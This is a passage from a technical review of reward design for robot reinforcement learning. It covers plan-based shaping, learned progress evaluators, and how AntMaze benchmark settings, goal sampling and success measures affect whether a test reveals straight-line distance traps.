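where Δ lies between 0 and 1, and g equals 1 on the plan and falls with distance from it. At the goal the reward is 1. With Δ = 0.5, an agent halfway along the plan and exactly on it earns 0.25 per step.

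Because this shaping is not potential-based, it can change the best policy. Schubert and colleagues guarantee only that an optimal agent still ends up where it would have without shaping, if the discount factor is high enough. With Δ = 0.5, an agent could receive almost 0.5 per step by waiting near the end of the plan, or 1 per step after reaching the goal. If reaching the goal takes 100 steps, a discount factor above 0.993 ensures that going to the goal is better.

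In a test of the reward, an arm had to push a large box across a table. The arm moved randomly in 10% of steps and could not carry out the plan exactly as given. With the reward, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. No agent did without shaping, or when the plan was used for potential-based shaping instead. The proposed explanation is that potential-based rewards for approaching a place and then leaving it cancel out, so an early episode that passes a useful place teaches the agent little about how to get there. *Learning to Execute*, a follow-up, applies a similar reward to many plans and trains one policy that takes the plan as input.

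The formula still uses distance to find the nearest point of the plan, which can recreate the trap. Suppose the plan lifts the object straight up, carries it across and lowers it onto the target. If the wall stood 6 cm from the start instead of 5, an object pressed against it would be closest to the last point of the plan, and the arm would earn nearly the full reward. Including the gripper's position in the state may prevent this, since the gripper would be on the wrong side of the wall, but requiring the agent to pass the points in order is safer.

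*Play2Perfect* (2026) gives the robot a bonus for reaching each of a few intermediate positions, and no reward based on distance. It finds these positions by reversing the motion that takes the parts apart. Because the reward is sparse, the robot needs some skill in advance, which it gets from an earlier phase of play.

Yamada and colleagues instead use the planner to change what the arm can do in one action, and they leave the reward as it was. In their method, MoPA-RL, the policy outputs a change in the joint angles. If the change is small, the arm carries it out directly, as it must when pushing or inserting something. If the change is large, a motion planner finds a collision-free path to the new position. One action can then take the hand over the side of a box, so the policy doesn't have to discover the climb through a long series of small moves that each lower its reward.

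The largest planned movement is ten times the largest direct one, so if an untrained policy chose all seven joint changes uniformly, only one action in ten million would be small enough to carry out directly. Yamada and colleagues rescale the policy's output, which raises that share to about 8%. Without rescaling, the arm failed to learn an assembly task.

Yamada and colleagues compared MoPA-RL with SAC, the algorithm it builds on, on four tasks: two pushing tasks among obstacles, lifting an object out of a box, and fitting the last leg to a table. Only MoPA-RL learned all four. Early in training on one pushing task, the robot's hand stayed close to its starting position under SAC but covered much more of the space under MoPA-RL. When the other table legs were removed, SAC learned the assembly as efficiently as MoPA-RL, which is good evidence that the obstacles had stopped it. All the tests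 were in simulation, where MoPA-RL's motion planner had an accurate model of every obstacle.

### Progress rewards learned from video

Writing stages or plans for every task takes work, so many researchers now train a network to judge progress from video. Most of these networks build on *vision-language models*, which learn from images and text together. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 such methods and tests 27 evaluators. Whether an evaluator rewards a necessary move away from the target depends on what it learned to treat as progress.

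An evaluator that compares the current image with an image of the goal can score a necessary detour as a setback, just as straight-line distance can. Many other evaluators learn from successful demonstrations, with each frame labeled by the fraction of time elapsed. If a demonstrator spends the fourth second of a ten-second video lifting an object over a wall, those frames get labels between 0.3 and 0.4, so the lift counts as progress. But an evaluator trained this way may also reward waiting or needless retreat.

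Other methods learn the steps of the task. *ProcVLM* (2026) lists the remaining actions before it estimates progress, and its training labels divide progress among the subtasks. It can count lifting the object as progress if that step is on the list. Liang and colleagues point out that a wrong list produces a smooth score for the wrong procedure.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people mark the stages and mistakes in over 3,000 robot episodes. Each stage counts for a fixed share of the task. Progress rises steadily within a stage, whichever way the hand moves, and falls only during a marked mistake, such as dropping the object. In one task, the robot turns a medicine bottle towards a camera, puts it in a basket, and then moves its arms back. All of this counts as progress, although much of it brings the bottle no closer to the basket.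 On a parcel-handling task, their model estimated progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier stage-based model. However, the labels are specific to each task, so the learned reward loses some of its convenience.

Liang and colleagues' tests show how often evaluators score progress as a setback, though they do not isolate necessary detours. The test videos show real robots succeeding, failing and recovering, and annotators marked when each part of the task was achieved or undone. The table gives results for five of the evaluators on changes where the task advanced or went backwards. Robo-Dopamine compares images from before and after a change, Robometer estimates progress and also learns from comparisons between episodes, and VLAC-Cut learned from episodes with failures and recoveries. GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose model.

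| Evaluator | Real advances it recognised | Real setbacks it recognised | Share of its reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcVLM | 54% | 47% | 13% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B) | 59% | 52% | 16% |
| Robometer | 87% | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 92% | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two images | 92% | 36% | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, viewing the whole video | 60% | 24% | 74% |

About nine in ten of these changes were advances, so an evaluator that always reported progress would score 100% in the first column. The last column matters more for detours. For most of these evaluators, the task was usually advancing when they reported a setback, so using them as rewards would have penalized useful moves. Evaluators that first named the current stage still reported a setback in about a third of real advances.

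The opposite error is also common. In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the whole shelf. Of the nine evaluators Liang and colleagues plotted, five gave lower scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before. For nearly two thirds of all evaluators, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most episodes that included setbacks or ended unfinished.

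Judging whole episodes worked much better. The best evaluators picked the most complete of several attempts at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. Liang and colleagues conclude that the strongest evaluators are good enough to select and filter episodes, but that none is yet good enough to provide a reward at every step. Training against a fixed learned reward is particularly risky because the policy will learn to exploit the reward's errors. They cite *CriticHack* (2026), where such training raised task success but also made the robot handle the wrong object more often.

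Before using a learned reward on a task with an obstacle, such as a wall, a designer can test it on three short recordings: one in which the robot lifts the object over the wall, one in which it presses the object against the wall, and one in which it holds still. The reward should rise steadily only in the first. If it also rises in the second, it is probably close to a measure of straight-line distance to the goal, and if it rises in the third, it probably depends on elapsed time.

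## Testing on U-shaped and multi-room AntMaze tasks

AntMaze is a family of tasks in which a simulated four-legged ant with eight motorised joints has to learn to walk from scratch and find its way round walls. Researchers often use these tasks to show that a method can handle misleading distances, but AntMaze tests vary widely in difficulty. In the same U-shaped maze, an agent that can't leave a dead end can score anything from 0 to about 80%, depending on how the test samples starts and goals.

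### From one maze to a family of tests

Nachum and colleagues built the U-shaped AntMaze that many later researchers adapted. Seven open blocks, each 8 units across, form a U around a wall that is 16 units long and 8 units thick. The ant starts at one end of the U, at (0, 0), and the test target is at the other end, at (0, 16). At each of 500 steps, the ant's reward is the negative of its straight-line distance to the target. It succeeds if it is within 5 units of the target on the last step.

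The companion tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall, add a block that the ant can move. In Ant Push, the target is at (0, 19), and an ant that walks straight ahead blocks the only opening and ends up about 7 units short. In Ant Fall, the ant stands on a platform 4 units high and faces a chasm 8 units wide. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) points out that a greedy policy walks towards the target and falls in. These dead ends are worse than the one in the U-shaped maze because the ant can't undo its mistake within the episode, so it has to learn to avoid them.

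Later papers kept the name Ant Maze but changed the details. *Composing Task-Agnostic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the test target at (0, 19) and sets the ant's motor torque limit to 150 units, which Nachum and colleagues had cut to 30. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shrinks the success radius to 2 units, uses a sparse reward, and draws both the start and the goal from anywhere in the maze. It treats the original trip from (0, 0) to (0, 16) as a separate hard task. Kim and colleagues add a W-shaped maze with random starts and a U-shaped maze where random noise shifts the ant's position at every step.

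The size of a "large" Ant Maze varies between papers. In *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (2024), it is 24 × 24, the same size as the original maze. HIRO scored 57% there and 71% in the standard maze, compared with 99% in the original experiments. On Ant Push it scored 0%, compared with 92% originally. The paper also includes a multi-room task, Ant FourRooms, where five methods scored between 0 and 93%.

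*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) turned AntMaze into a test of learning from recorded data. The agent receives a million recorded steps and cannot practise in the maze. The three layouts are called umaze, medium and large, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. To record the trips, a planner chose waypoints and a trained policy walked the ant between them. Some datasets contain trips between random places, some between hand-picked places, and one contains trips from a fixed start to a specific goal. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), test episodes last up to 700 steps in the umaze and 1,000 in the others.

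*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) extends D4RL. It keeps the medium and large layouts and adds a giant maze twice the size of the large one, as well as a maze with teleporters, in which one of the three exits is a dead end. The longest ant trips take at least about 1,000 steps, compared with about 400 in D4RL. Each task's score is the average success rate over five fixed pairs of start and goal.

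In JaxGCRL, the agent must collect its own data. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, moved the simulation onto graphics processors, so 10 million training steps take about ten minutes. The suite has three ant mazes and its own version of Ant Push. Its U-shaped maze has the same seven-cell layout as the original. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes the seven cells as a fixed starting cell and six possible goal cells.

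| Test | Start and goal in the test | Reward or data | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ant Maze | Opposite ends of the U | Minus straight-line distance at every step | 500 steps | Within 5 units on the last step |
| D4RL | Fixed start, goal in one corner | Recorded trips, sparse reward | 700 or 1,000 steps | Reaching the goal |
| OGBench | Five fixed pairs | Recorded trips, no reward | Trips of up to about 1,000 steps for the ant | Reaching the goal, which ends the episode |
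| JaxGCRL | Fixed start, goal drawn from a list | Sparse reward | 1,000 steps | Within 0.5 units at any moment |

### How the choice of goals changes the difficulty

An agent that has learned nothing about walls can still reach some goals in the seven-cell U. Suppose it always moves to the neighbouring cell with the shortest straight-line distance to the goal, and stops when no neighbour is closer than its current cell. It reaches a goal at the bend because each move along the first leg and round the bend brings it closer. It fails only when the goal is well into the opposite leg.

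| How the test draws the start and the goal | Success of the agent that heads straight for the goal |
|---|---|
| Start at one end, goal at the other | 0% |
| Start at one end, goal in any of the other six cells | 67% |
| Start and goal in any two different cells | 76% to 81%, depending on how it breaks ties |

A score of 67% in such a maze can therefore mean that an agent reaches each goal in two thirds of its attempts, or that it always reaches four goals but never the two deceptive ones. Telling these cases apart requires a separate score for each goal.

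The goals used in training matter even more. Nachum and colleagues tested the ant only on reaching the far end but trained it on targets from the whole 24 × 24 square. Of the square's nine blocks, five contain targets that pose no trap, two are filled by the wall, and two are in the leg beyond the bend. In more than half of the training episodes, reducing the straight-line distance therefore moves the ant the right way, and the ant learns to walk and to turn the corner.

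The remaining targets form a hidden curriculum, because the dead end gets deeper gradually. Suppose the target is at (x, 16), in the far leg. An ant that heads straight for it ends up against the wall at (x, 4), 12 units away. To get out, the ant has to pass the corner of the wall at (12, 4), which is √((12 − x)² + 144) units from the target, so its distance to the target has to increase by √((12 − x)² + 144) − 12.

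| Target | Distance at the wall | Distance at the corner | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 16), just past the bend | 12 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| (5, 16) | 12 | 13.9 | 1.9 |
| (0, 16), the test target | 12 | 17.0 | 5.0 |

The ant can escape the shallowest of these traps through ordinary variation in its movements. Once it has learned to reach (10, 16) by going round the bend, it is likely to try the same route for (9, 16). An agent trained only on (0, 16) faces the full trap from the first episode and has no easier goals to learn from.

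Random starts have much the same effect as random goals if some of the starts lie beyond the bend. A score from an agent trained with goals or starts all over the maze is therefore not a reliable guide to how a robot will cope with one distant goal.

### Which settings test for distance traps

A test shows whether a method can escape a trap created by straight-line distance only if the reward uses that distance, the agent starts at a fixed point inside the trap's basin, every training goal is at the far end, and the agent has no data from beyond the bend. In Trott and colleagues' ant experiment, Sibling Rivalry escaped the trap and plain PPO did not. The experiment came close to meeting these conditions, since all its goals were at the far end.

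For the maze to test exploration rather than the reward, making the trip must also have a higher return than waiting at the wall. The original maze doesn't meet this condition for an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.99, as an earlier calculation showed. The designer can meet it by giving the distance reward only at the end of the episode or by using a high enough discount factor.

With a sparse reward, the maze tests whether the agent can find a distant goal without guidance. That is also difficult, but the reward doesn't pull the ant towards the wall. In JaxGCRL, Bortkiewicz and colleagues gave all their baselines a sparse reward, but *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* reports that the default reward for the same U-shaped maze includes a term for speed towards the goal. If the program measures that speed along the straight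 line to the goal, the term rewards the ant for running at the wall. Papers that use this maze need to state which reward they used.

Other tests give the agent a fixed dataset. Fu and colleagues write that this makes it possible to study how an agent assigns credit for a delayed reward separately from how it explores. The agent may still have to combine trips from the data, and they intended AntMaze to test this. Park and colleagues consider that D4RL's ant mazes don't really do so. In their own *stitch* data, each trip covers at most four cells, and the agent has to join as many as eight trips.

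A learned distance can recreate the trap even without a distance reward. Klein and colleagues found that their flat networks' distance estimates pointed into the wall of a U-shaped maze. A sparse-reward or self-supervised test can therefore reveal a distance trap, but only if the experimenter looks at where the ant goes.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The smaller ant mazes are close to solved when data is supplied. With *navigate* data, the best of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested in 2024 reached 96% in the medium maze and 91% in the large one. The six methods scored far lower in the giant maze and with poorer data, where newer methods have improved most. The later results in the table come from ReQRL and GAS, two methods discussed earlier.

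| Robot, maze and data | Best of six methods in 2024 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large, *explore* | 10% | 92% (GAS) |
| Ant, giant, *navigate* | 65% | 77% (ReQRL) |
| Ant, giant, *stitch* | 2% | 72% (GAS) |
| Humanoid, giant, *navigate* | 12% | 86% (ReQRL) |

The ant can now solve the large maze even with data from random movement, but it still fails about a quarter of the time in the giant maze. The larger "colossal" maze that Zheng and colleagues built also remains unsolved.

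Two of OGBench's variations were much harder in 2024, and the progress in the table doesn't directly apply to them. The first adds chance through teleporters. QRL, which assumes that an action always has the same result, reached 86% with a point robot in the large maze but only 4% in the teleporter maze, which is the same size. For the ant, the best score with teleporters was 53%. The second variation gives the ant only camera images. The best method reached 84% in the large maze with *navigate* data, but no method got above 0% there with *explore* data.

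D4RL's older mazes remain in use, although their simulator software is no longer maintained. *Minari* (2026) regenerated the datasets with current software and retested six standard methods, whose average normalised scores over the ant mazes ranged from 31.9 to 72.8. The new data differ from the old, so these scores cannot be compared directly with those in earlier papers.

Mazes where the agent collects its own data are further from being solved. Bortkiewicz and colleagues reported that contrastive learning, the strongest method they tested, reached about 40% success in their Ant Big Maze after 300 million steps. In the U-shaped maze for a simulated humanoid, the best agents of Klein and colleagues spent only a small part of each episode at the goal. In 2026, SAC with hindsight relabelling still failed in ant mazes with a single distant goal.

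The most direct test of distance traps gives the ant a reward based on straight-line distance, a single far goal and no prior data. None of these recent results comes from that setting. The closest is the G-shaped maze of Henaff and colleagues, but its agent was a point that didn't have to learn to walk. Progress on the harder benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a new method will escape a dead end under a straight-line reward.

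Quality-diversity methods, which collect many different behaviours, also depend heavily on data. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, found that the performance of methods that search over network weights fell to near zero in the medium ant maze, while searching within a model pretrained on recorded movement worked well.

### A test protocol

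A designer can build a more informative test from the original maze by changing one thing at a time.

1. **Start with a straight corridor.** Make it as long as the route through the U, and keep the robot, the reward and the time limit the same. In a straight corridor, straight-line and shortest-path distance are equal, so a failure here has nothing to do with misleading distances. The ant may simply be unable to walk that far.

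2. **Lengthen the U in stages.** The distance between the start and the goal stays at 16 units, and only the legs grow. The time limit should grow with the route, or the longest mazes will test speed. The table keeps the original ratio of 500 steps to 48 units.

| Length of each leg | Route | Detour ratio | Climb | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 32 units | 2 | 0.6 units | 333 steps |
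| 16 units (the original) | 48 units | 3 | 5.0 units | 500 steps |
| 32 units | 80 units | 5 | 18.5 units | 833 steps |

3. **Train and score on the far goal alone.** A second set of runs with goals from the whole maze then shows how much the hidden curriculum contributes. Both sets should report success at the far goal separately.

4. **Run the same algorithm with a shortest-path reward.** This baseline shows what the algorithm can do when the reward doesn't mislead it. Its score is a more useful comparison than a published score from a different algorithm.

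5. **Map where episodes end.** A trapped ant's final positions should cluster against the wall, near (0, 4). Maps of visited positions also show whether the ant is exploring at all. In *SHIRO* (2022), such maps show HIRO searching repeatedly around its starting position before it learned to reach the goal. That is a different problem from being stuck at the wall, though both give a success rate of zero.

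6. **Use at least ten training runs.** A run tends either to find the way out or to stay trapped, so the number of runs matters more than the number of test episodes. A method that escapes in 45% of runs has a 5% chance of failing in all of five runs, but only a 0.3% chance of failing in all of ten.

The first, second and fourth steps together show the likely cause of a failure.

| Straight corridor | U, shortest-path reward | U, straight-line reward | Likely explanation |
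|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The ant can't walk far enough in the time |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Cornering, the time limit or the learning algorithm |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Straight-line distance is trapping the ant |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The method copes at this length, so lengthen the legs |

An average over thousands of test episodes can come from only a few training runs, and those runs can differ widely. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) follows OGBench's rules and averages over 6,000 test episodes from eight training runs. In OGBench's teleporter maze with *explore* data, the best method had a mean success rate of 34%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across runs.

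Testing at distances the agent didn't train on is also useful. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the success rate at twice a set distance by the success rate at that distance. In the U-shaped maze, a high ratio would suggest that the agent has learned to follow a route and not just memorised one trip.

### What can make a score misleading

In the ordinary test, a humanoid that vaults the wall counts as a success even though it did not go around it. The experimenter can make the wall too high to climb, or require the robot to pass through the bend before its arrival counts. This check also catches simulator errors that let a leg or the whole body pass through the wall.

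A success radius measured in a straight line can extend through a wall. In the original maze, an ant pressed against the near side of the wall is still 12 units from the goal, so a radius of 5 is safe. But researchers often rescale mazes, and this distance is 1.5 times the block width. With 3-unit blocks it falls to 4.5, so a radius of 5 would count an ant in the dead end as having reached the goal. Thin partitions make the problem worse. Measuring the radius along the shortest path through the maze prevents it.

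AntMaze benchmarks define success differently. The original test checks the ant's position on the last step, so an ant that reaches the goal and walks past it can fail. JaxGCRL counts an episode as a success if the ant is within the goal radius at any point. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw their humanoid fling itself at the goal and immediately fall, which counts as a success under this measure, so they also report the time spent near the goal. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses that time as its main measure. It depends on both route-finding and balance, so an ant that finds the way every time but arrives late can score below one that reaches only the nearby goals and stands still there.

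A single fixed goal can make an agent look better than it is, as averages over easy goals usually do. D4RL's standard test always runs from the bottom left of the maze to the top right. *Planning Transformer* (2024) reports that its agent did better on this route than it would have on random goals, because the ant tended to head for the top right corner anyway. To avoid this bias, *Goal-conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning through State Space Partitioning* (2023) scores agents on both the usual corner and goals spread over the whole maze. In a U-shaped maze, an experimenter can check for it by swapping the start and goal, or mirroring the maze, and training again. A method that succeeds in only one version probably depends on which direction its ant happens to learn to walk.

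Some AntMaze setups build knowledge of the maze into the reward or the data. A shortest-path reward gives the agent the right direction at every step, so success with it is not evidence that the agent can explore. The protocol therefore uses it only as a baseline. Other forms of this help are less obvious. D4RL's trajectories follow a planner that had access to the map, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* notes that they cover only a narrow part of the maze as a result. JaxGCRL draws its goals from a list of open positions, which gives the agent targets all along the route. In OGBench's image-based mazes, Park and colleagues coloured the floor so that the ant can tell where it is. These choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would have none of this help.
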